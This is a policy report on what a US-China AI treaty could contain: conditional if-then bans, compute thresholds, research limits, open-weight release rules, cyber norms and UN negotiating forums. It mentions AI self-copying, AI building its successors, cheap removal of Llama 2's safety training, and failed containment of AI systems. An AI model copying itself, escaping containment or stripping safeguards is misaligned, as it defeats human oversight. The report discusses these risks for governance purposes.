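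A treaty could also ban models that can do specific dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, without restricting large models that are harmless. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if a frontier model turns out to have a dangerous ability. The nonprofit's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the trigger as a finding by AI safety institutes that the risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable.

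In the procedure Scholefield and colleagues propose, the institutes set and revise a compute threshold to identify the models that need attention. Public testers with access to the models' inner workings then examine each of these models at intervals during training, while auditors check the developer's security and management. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If the institutes are not convinced, the developer's government must make the developer pause.

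An opinion article in the South China Morning Post made the political argument for this design in 2025. Neither power wants to regulate alone, and a treaty would bind both. People also disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, but a conditional treaty imposes few burdens until the danger is close. Even a government that considers the danger imaginary could sign, since it would expect the restrictions never to take effect.

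The whole treaty depends on the tests, which is a weakness because small changes in how testers word a question can alter the results considerably, and nobody can list every harmful ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that answers hard questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. He recommends tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

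The wording of a treaty's trigger for a ban would matter a great deal. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts. A treaty that banned models averaging more than 20 steps would have allowed Kimi K3, but a ban on any model that ever finished the attack would have covered it.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting until a test reveals a dangerous ability, because by then the model already exists and governments must control its use and prevent the theft of its weights as well as stop further training. Supporters of a conditional treaty can answer that negotiators could set the trigger well below the dangerous level, and could also require developers to prove safety instead of requiring regulators to prove danger. But developers can't yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so a strict burden of proof would come close to a ban. Martin and Kelly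 (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful and argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Another weakness of a conditional treaty is that each country's own institute might decide whether the restrictions take effect. Because of secrecy, it might be the only institute able to test that country's models thoroughly, so the others would have to accept its verdict. If an American institute judged a risk "unacceptable", it would have to halt American companies while Chinese companies carried on. It would therefore be under great pressure to find the risk acceptable. Governments could reduce that pressure by writing the tests and the failing scores into an annex before anyone knew whose model would fail first.

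### Particular uses and the call for red lines

The Lima principle on nuclear weapons restricts a use of AI but does not limit how powerful a model may be. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for many more prohibitions of this sort. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to apply them.

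The Call leaves those prohibitions open, but its supporters suggest examples. Some are uses, such as mass surveillance, social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. Others are behaviors a model should never show, even if its user asks, such as copying itself without permission or helping to design a biological weapon. A ban on a use mainly binds the people and governments that have the model, while a ban on a behavior binds the developer, who has to train the model to refuse.

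Leaving the list open probably helped the organizers collect signatures from people who would disagree about its contents. It also left governments the hardest work, agreeing on the list, and with less than a month to go they have not done so.

Rules on use have the advantage of leaving ordinary uses of AI alone. A hospital could have the most powerful model in the world as long as it used it for medicine. But a model that can write software can also write malicious software, and anyone who runs it on private computers can do this unseen. Governments also want some of the uses a treaty might ban. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bans therefore look most promising for uses that neither government wants.

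### Research and AI that builds its successors

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. If AI systems could do all of this work, each generation might build a better one within months, leaving governments little time to react. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before that point. But none of the three draft treaties has a separate clause on AI that develops AI. Their limits on training and, in the two 2025 drafts, on research are meant to prevent it indirectly.

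The research clause in Scher and colleagues' agreement covers much better training methods for general-purpose AI, training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Officials would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing a disease, would remain unrestricted.

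The proposal itself calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". American law provides a partial precedent by treating some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule violates the right to free speech. Machine learning is a much larger field than nuclear weapons research and has many more harmless uses.

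The best argument for the clause is that if methods keep improving, officials will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers. That would be far more intrusive than restricting the work of several thousand specialists. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It would still be very hard to stop a few people with a good idea and ordinary equipment.

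A narrower rule could allow human research but require human approval at set stages when companies use AI to design or train a stronger model. Both governments might accept this more easily, since they already say that humans should stay in control. But a company could comply by having an engineer approve hundreds of changes a day, which would give humans little control. Outsiders would also struggle to detect violations, because they would need to know what an existing model is working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

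The draft treaty would leave existing models running, based on an August 2025 judgment that they did not obviously seem able to speed up the path to superintelligence much by themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules on what the strongest existing models may do, and the draft has hardly any.

### Release of weights

Limits on training do little to control a strong model that is already public, and removing its safeguards takes very little compute. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. The draft's limit on further training is far too high to prevent this kind of retraining.

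Miotti's treaty would require governments to prohibit the transfer, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP. In 2023 that would have affected few models. Today the ban would make it illegal to keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone has been able to download for two years, and would shut down the main AI services in both countries. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using models already released, and limit only how far anyone may develop them.

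A treaty could require developers to test future models before release and keep the weights private if a model exceeded a set level of danger. The rule would have to be narrow, because open models let universities, small companies and poorer countries use AI without depending on a foreign supplier. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China begin with common standards for open models that could help someone make biological or similar weapons. This seems the most achievable restriction on models themselves, since it would protect both governments from third parties and China has already shown some interest in keeping its best models closed.

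### The draft texts side by side

| Text | Limits | Who joins and who decides | Main duties | Exceptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards above 10^21 | Open to all states, which promise to negotiate an agency | Declare large stocks of chips; be able to halt a training run quickly | None for armed forces | Ban stays until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build superhuman AI safely |
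| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of existing models; reporting from 10^22 | Open to all states; a 15-member council votes, usually by majority | Register clusters above 16 H100s; stop restricted research | Two thirds of the council can exempt safe activities | Unlimited; a year's notice to leave |
| Scher and colleagues | The same | Led by the United States and China, the only initial council members, each with a veto | The same, with approval by inspectors from both powers for runs above 10^22 | Technical staff can exempt safe activities unless either power objects | Unlimited; a year's notice to leave |
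| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed number; a pause when the risk is unacceptable | Must include the United States and China; safety institutes decide | Submit models to tests and developers to audits; cloud companies report customers' compute | None, even for an international laboratory | Not specified |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | None fixed | All governments | Agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 and create a body to apply them | Not specified | Not specified |

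The two 2025 drafts share most of their wording but distribute power very differently. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and none has a veto. A majority could order an inspection in California over American objections, and the Senate would not accept that. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the United States and China a veto each, but the two could then change the rules for other countries without their agreement.

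The later draft also exposes the two powers more to each other. Under the earlier text, a developer that reported a medium-sized run could go ahead after 30 days if the agency neither answered nor asked for more time. Under the later one, an American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval at the site, and the technical staff may examine all the code and data. An official from either country could therefore hold up a training run by a company from the other. The inspections might reassure both sides that nobody was cheating, but companies would see them as an opportunity for industrial espionage.

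Whether a limit works could depend on its definitions. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, that definition would miss most of the computation in modern training, which uses shorter numbers. The 2025 drafts count operations in whatever format gives the higher total. They also presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so no one has to prove intent.

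According to MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries that stay outside, though they need not enforce the ban on those countries themselves. A member that leaves must first give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to dismantle its AI industry to satisfy a treaty it had just decided to leave. For them, the clause is mostly a warning about how the other would react.

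### Revising the limits

A fixed ceiling restricts AI less as methods improve, so every draft includes a way to change it. Miotti would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year. That may not be often enough, since Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who recommend reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months. In an emergency, both 2025 drafts let the head of the technical staff change a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the earlier draft requires a majority of the council to keep the change, while the later one lets either power cancel it.

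Scher and colleagues argue that requiring agreement to change the limits protects them from governments that want to relax them. But a government that wants weaker limits could veto each reduction while better training methods made more capable models possible under the old ceiling. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but officials would find it the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

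Negotiators could instead make the ceiling fall each year unless both governments voted to keep it. To match the historical rate of progress in training methods, it would drop from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP in two years and to about 10^22 in four. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall, from 16 to fewer than two after two years and to a fraction of one chip after four. By then the rules would cover computers in offices and homes. A compute limit can therefore work for several years, but probably not permanently unless progress in training methods also slows.

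## What a treaty could say about cyber capabilities

Limits on training would delay stronger models, but they wouldn't stop anyone from attacking computers with the models and tools that exist now. A treaty would need separate rules for such attacks. Governments have discussed rules of this kind at the United Nations since the late 1990s, and have produced a list of voluntary norms, a permanent forum and a convention against cybercrime that is not yet in force. None of these bans governments from building or keeping tools for cyberattacks.

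### The eleven norms of 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on in June 2015. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or harm the emergency teams that respond to attacks on its networks. They should not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. They should help a country under attack when it asks, cooperate against criminals and terrorists, protect their own infrastructure and respect human rights online. They should also encourage people to report software flaws, try to keep harmful hidden functions out of products, and consider all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident. The remaining norm is a general promise to cooperate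 on security.

The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote. Three months after the experts finished, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping also welcomed it, so the United States and China have already endorsed the same list of norms. The simplest cyber clause in a treaty would make some of them binding.

The norm on infrastructure would need rewording before it could go into a treaty. It covers only attacks "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, and governments disagree about what that law requires online. Only 37 states have published their positions on the question, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). A government that considers its own attack lawful could therefore claim to have kept the norm.

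The norm also forbids causing damage but not preparing to cause it. In February 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for China's government had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denied it. If the agencies were right, the hackers could have caused blackouts in a war over Taiwan, but merely keeping that access did not break the norm. A useful treaty would have to forbid keeping such access too, and both countries' intelligence services would probably resist that.

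### From working groups to a permanent forum

The 2015 group of experts was the fourth of six. The fifth could not agree on a report in 2017, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel processes, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. By 2021 both had reaffirmed the eleven norms, and the sixth group of experts had added guidance on how to apply them. A working group open to all UN members then met until July 2025.

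Delegations spoke more than 800 times about norms in that last group, mostly without changing their positions. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the split. Russia, Cuba, Iran and several others argued that voluntary norms could not keep the peace and asked for a binding treaty. The United States, Canada, Germany and others replied that the real problem was states ignoring the norms they already had. China took a middle position and said governments could apply the existing norms and write new ones at the same time.

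The American reply is partly convincing, because a state that breaks a public promise may well break a treaty. But it also suits countries with strong cyber forces, which lose nothing while the rules stay voluntary.

The disagreement has moved to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in New York in July 2026. Each five-year cycle will have a plenary in each of the first four years and a review in the fifth. The body decides by consensus, so any member can block a text, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains. Members can also block outside expert organizations from taking part without giving a reason, and have already blocked 50 of the 92 that applied.

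Russia again called for binding agreements at the July session, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The Mechanism is very unlikely to produce a binding agreement because it needs everyone's consent. EU Cyber Direct expects more modest results, such as turning the UN's directory of national contacts into a tool that officials can use in a crisis. The Mechanism's first chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. That could help, since some delegations in July wanted to leave AI to other UN forums even though they described how much AI helps attackers.

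The Mechanism's two specialist groups, which are supposed to handle the technical detail, meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Governments with very different views of the internet have written one binding treaty on cybercrime. Russia circulated a draft in 2017, and two years later the UN General Assembly voted to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union objected because they preferred the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that 82 countries have joined. The Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

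The UN Cybercrime Convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The three are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. China has signed, but the United States has not. Russia, which proposed the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported in August.

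Members must criminalize hacking, online fraud and several other acts, and help one another investigate. For instance, if Brazilian police are pursuing a gang whose server is in Thailand, they could ask Thailand to preserve the data and hand it over. Members must also be able to record a suspect's internet traffic as it happens.

Human rights groups object mainly to how far this help extends. Members must share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Many governments punish criticism that severely. A state may refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, but two governments that jail dissidents would have no reason to refuse each other. The convention leaves most other safeguards to national law. Technology companies add that it doesn't clearly protect researchers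 who break into systems to find and report flaws.

Some governments already want to extend the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals for a meeting in January 2027. China would make it a crime to spread false information deliberately with AI. Russia would add extremism, some statements about history and a general clause for other harmful acts. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds a new crime. Their caution seems right, because a shared law against "false information" would require American and Chinese prosecutors to agree on what is true.

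The convention would do little to restrain governments. It deals with criminals, while the attacks that might start a war come from armed forces and intelligence agencies. A treaty can also take a long time. Nine years after Russia's draft, the convention still needs 37 more ratifications.

### The 2015 accord on commercial theft

The United States and China have agreed once before to limit their own hacking. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also records a promise to respond promptly to requests for help against cyberattacks, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for problems in handling those requests.

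The pledge did not forbid ordinary spying. Earlier that year the US government had discovered that intruders, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had copied the personnel records of about 21 million people. The pledge still allowed such operations, which American agencies wanted to keep carrying out themselves. It banned only theft to benefit companies. Both sides could accept this because the United States said it did not steal for its companies and China denied stealing at all.

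Obama was openly doubtful at the joint press conference, asking "Are words followed by action?" and repeating a threat of sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015).

Intrusions did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. SecurityWeek reported that FireEye had counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. Breaches fell by 90 percent in the two years to June 2016, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers, so it had no obvious reason to invent a decline.

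But it is hard to give the accord all the credit, because the decline began first. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates its start to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and suggests several other causes. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and bringing their hacking under central control, which would have ended some officers' private thefts. An American company had exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and the Justice Department charged five of its officers in May 2014. The United States then threatened sanctions. The steepest fall occurred in the summer of 2015, just before the summit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. That timing fits the sanctions threat best, with the accord giving Beijing a dignified way to accept a change it had already begun to make.

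Some of the fall may also have come from hackers getting better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins that somebody noticed, and it thought the remaining attacks had become more focused. CIO's *FireEye* reported that 13 of the 72 groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe or Japan in the months after the accord. It was unclear whether the Chinese government had ordered those attacks or what the thieves wanted the data for. This uncertainty weakens a rule based on the purpose of a theft. Plans for a jet engine are useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and the victim can't tell which of them will use the files.

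The accord weakened as relations worsened. The two governments held the ministerial dialogue three times under Obama and its replacement once under Donald Trump, in October 2017. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from more than 45 American technology companies and organizations on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had broken its promise. China again denied the accusations.

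Still, a narrow promise probably helped reduce one kind of attack for about two years. There were no inspectors, but private companies could see roughly what was happening, and the United States had a penalty ready.

### Proposals for something broader

In February 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect civilians in war, and Smith wanted governments to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. They would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding, selling or using them, and limit the cyber weapons they built. An independent organization, which Smith compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate major attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

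Three months later the WannaCry attack locked up computers around the world, including those of many British hospitals. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Smith, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a tool to attack that flaw, and thieves had stolen it. The theft strengthened the case for his rule on reporting flaws. It also helps to explain why no major power took up the plan, since governments would have had to give up tools that their spies used regularly. The investigating body would also have depended on secret intelligence that states did not want to share. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies pledged not to help any government attack innocent people, but their pledge could not bind governments.

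In 2011, and again in January 2015, Russia, China and several Central Asian states sent the UN a voluntary "international code of conduct for information security". Russia has separately promoted a binding convention. By Kastelic's account, its latest outline, from December 2024, had six co-sponsors: Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. China was not among them, which suggests that its support for a cyber treaty has limits.

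Western governments refused both texts largely because of the word "information". They use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers and networks. Russia and China also want protection from information that might weaken the state, so a foreign news site could count as a threat, as a virus does. A treaty that lists forbidden damage to machines would avoid most of this dispute, but it would leave out the protection from information that Russia and China want most.

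### Why cyber weapons resist arms control

Arms control usually depends on being able to tell a weapon from something harmless, which is hard when attackers and defenders use the same software. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that companies buy to attack their own networks and find the weak points. Criminals use stolen copies to attack other people's networks. A treaty that banned such programs would hurt defenders first, because they obey the law.

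A ban on cyber weapons would also be hard to verify because software can be copied. When the Soviet Union destroyed a missile in front of American inspectors, both sides knew there was one missile fewer. But a government could delete an attack program in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a memory stick.

Even an honest government would find it hard to declare its cyber weapons. A missile still works after the other side learns about it, but many cyber weapons depend on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Once the maker finds out, it can fix the flaw, and the weapon stops working on every updated computer. Declaring a stockpile would therefore destroy much of it, and inspectors would learn how to attack anyone who had not yet updated.

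Victims also struggle to prove who attacked them. Hackers usually work through other people's computers in several countries, and some plant false evidence. When malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, parts of the code seemed to point to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Investigators often find the culprit, but they may need months, and the best proof may come from spying that a government won't reveal. A president who wants to punish a violation has to act sooner and persuade other countries with less evidence.

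Attacking also takes fewer people than defending. FireEye (2015) testified to a US congressional commission that one attacker could make work for hundreds or thousands of defenders. A state that gave up its cyber forces could rebuild a modest force fairly quickly with a few skilled people, so its promise would give a rival little lasting safety.

### Rules on targets, conduct and possession

These difficulties affect some rules much more than others. A treaty could forbid attacks on particular targets, regulate what states do, or limit the tools they may have.

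| Possible rule | What the other side could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on hospitals, power grids or emergency response teams | The damage, and sometimes an intruder in the network | Who was responsible, for weeks or months |
| No intrusion into nuclear command systems | An intruder, if the owner finds one | Intrusions that nobody finds; whether the aim was spying or sabotage |
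| No theft for commercial gain | That data has gone | The purpose of the theft |
| Answer a request for help within a fixed time | Whether an answer came, and when | Whether the answer was honest |
| Report newly found flaws to the maker | The flaws that a state reports | The flaws that it keeps |
| No stockpiles of attack tools | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A ban on possessing cyber capabilities would be the hardest rule to verify, because even very intrusive inspections could not confirm compliance. Rules on targets would be easier to verify because the victim has evidence of the attack. The United States could know that a hospital in Ohio had lost its records without searching a Chinese military base, though it would still need to identify the attacker.

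Nuclear command systems are the most important target to protect. If China found an American program inside the computers that control its missiles, it might conclude that a first strike was coming, even if the program had only been collecting information. Both governments would be safer if neither broke into the other's systems. But each also wants warning of the other's plans, and a government would be reluctant to announce that its own network had been broken into. A promise to stay out would have to depend mainly on self-interest, like the Lima principle.

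The easiest rule to check is the duty to answer. Suppose an attack on a Chicago water company comes from a server in Shanghai. Under a binding version of the 2015 promise, the American government could ask China to shut the server down and explain what it had found, perhaps within 48 hours. If China didn't reply, it would have broken the treaty whether or not it was behind the attack, which avoids much of the problem of proving who was responsible. The rule would not catch a government that replied but lied, though a long record of unhelpful answers would count against that government.

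### What AI has changed

Because of AI, the shortage of expert hackers offers less protection than it once did. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, notes that Mythos could turn the flaws it found into working attacks without human help. Discoveries of software flaws have surged this year. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. These companies sell AI and security products and could benefit from such a warning, but tests of frontier models by the American and British governments support it.

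Defenders use the same models. A software company can search its own code before criminals do, and a repaired flaw is useless to every attacker. The danger is greatest after someone finds a flaw and before users install the repair. Hospitals and water companies are often slow to update their systems, so a sudden wave of discoveries may hurt them even if it makes software safer in the end.

This could also change how governments think about secret stockpiles of software flaws. A flaw that an intelligence agency might once have used for years may now stay useful only until someone else's AI model finds it, so the agency would give up less by reporting it. But the agency can also use AI to find replacements, so it is unclear whether it would be more willing overall to accept a reporting rule.

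The discoveries now extend to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In July Anthropic published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The weaknesses reported in December are more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

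The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and should also withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA advised moving to such methods immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. After the July results, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI's new skill had come at a good time because the world was already replacing its old encryption.

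The December case is a useful test of a duty to report flaws. A government that learned of such a weakness first could use it to read a rival's messages. Instead, the United States publicly told everyone to change their encryption, and China can follow that advice as easily as anyone. The companies have kept their methods secret, which seems sensible while so many systems remain exposed, but they have also withheld the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, a treaty that required states to warn others within, say, 90 days would be hard to enforce, because outsiders would not know when the 90 days had begun.

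Beijing also has reason to wonder what else American laboratories have found. Washington has the same worry about China, since, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their statement, laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. An agreement to warn each other of weaknesses in widely used encryption would serve both countries, because their banks and hospitals depend on many of the same encryption methods. Each would still be tempted to keep its best discoveries secret.

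### Keeping strong models from criminals

Bessent wants the AI talks to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and companies already do some of this. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

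A treaty could turn this practice into a common rule. Developers would test each frontier model's ability to attack computers, and a model above an agreed level would go to defenders first and to the public later, if at all. The public release of a model is visible to everyone, unlike a stockpile of secret flaws. Today's strongest models are also harder to hide than an attack program because they need large computers, though this advantage will shrink as smaller models improve.

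The two governments would have to agree on who counts as a defender. OpenAI chooses its own trusted testers, and China would be unlikely to accept a rule that let American hospitals repair their systems first and left Chinese hospitals exposed. China could reasonably ask for early warning of flaws in software its hospitals use. Washington could provide that through the software's makers without giving China the model.

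Rules about release and deliberate attacks would not cover accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as inadvertent. A treaty would also need to require containment of AI systems capable of such break-ins, and a warning, perhaps through the incident channel, when containment fails.

According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegations at the UN complained in July that states increasingly use criminal groups and activists to carry out deniable attacks. A government could sign a promise to keep strong models from criminals and then let a friendly gang use one. The best safeguard would be to make each state answerable for attacks from its territory once another state has reported them, whoever carries them out. The eleven norms already include something close to this, and Washington and Beijing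 could make it binding between themselves without waiting for the rest of the UN.

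## Who should negotiate it: the United Nations, a smaller group or the two powers alone

The United States and China could write an AI treaty by themselves, with a few other governments, or at the United Nations, where 193 states would have a say. A larger group would give the treaty more legitimacy but take longer to agree. It would also change the treaty's contents, because many governments care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Several forums are already competing to set AI rules, but none has produced rules that bind both the United States and China, the countries building the strongest models.

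### The United Nations

The UN's two new AI bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The compact isn't binding because it is part of an Assembly resolution, and no government had to sign or ratify it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides the UN's budget and a few other internal matters, but it can only recommend how governments should behave.

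UN initiatives of this kind can lead to binding rules. The General Assembly adopted a list of principles on outer space in 1963, and most of them became law in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, therefore goes too far in arguing that such initiatives cannot lead to binding rules on AI. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the space treaty, whereas the US government rejects global governance of AI, and Magliveras found in August that nobody at the UN was discussing an AI treaty.

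One of the new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, both support the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the panel's first report, from July. The report found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The software tasks that AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. If that trend held, the tasks would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold during two years of treaty talks.

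The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the panel's evidence. That should make the findings easier for both powers to accept. It also means a treaty would need another body to decide which models are too dangerous.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the second new body, met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who stressed economic growth and the adoption of AI. The Dialogue cannot make rules. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the Assembly has not yet authorized any later session.

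Even some UN officials doubt that the UN can produce a treaty soon. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. A colleague proposed technical standards as the most practical place to start. The ITU adopted a standard for comparing large AI models in March 2025, and a state-backed Chinese academy now leads an effort to build a shared testing system. This work could produce the common tests that a conditional treaty needs. But the people who write a test influence which models fail it, so American companies would be unwise to leave the work to others.

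### The Security Council and the next Secretary-General

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, at the meeting France convened. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticized exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models. Neither country offered to limit its own AI developers.

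The Council could still help keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The resolution bound all members at once, without ratification. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a similar rule for the strongest AI models, the Council could extend it to the whole world within weeks, unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. Some governments would surely object, as they did in 2004, that 15 countries were making law for everyone else.

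António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked for much more. At a press conference on 16 September, he said that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for checking their risks, and should work toward a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

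Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) described his ten years as an attempt to make the UN a forum for governing new technologies while major powers increasingly bypassed it. The General Assembly appoints his successor on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a candidate. The next Secretary-General therefore cannot be someone either country firmly opposes, which makes a confrontation with Washington over AI less likely. A successor whom both governments trust might be more useful as a host for quiet talks than as a campaigner for a world regulator.

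### Autonomous weapons: a test of consensus

Governments have already tried to write binding rules on one use of AI through a process that gives every participant a veto. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its members have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They held a review conference in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement or were open to one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

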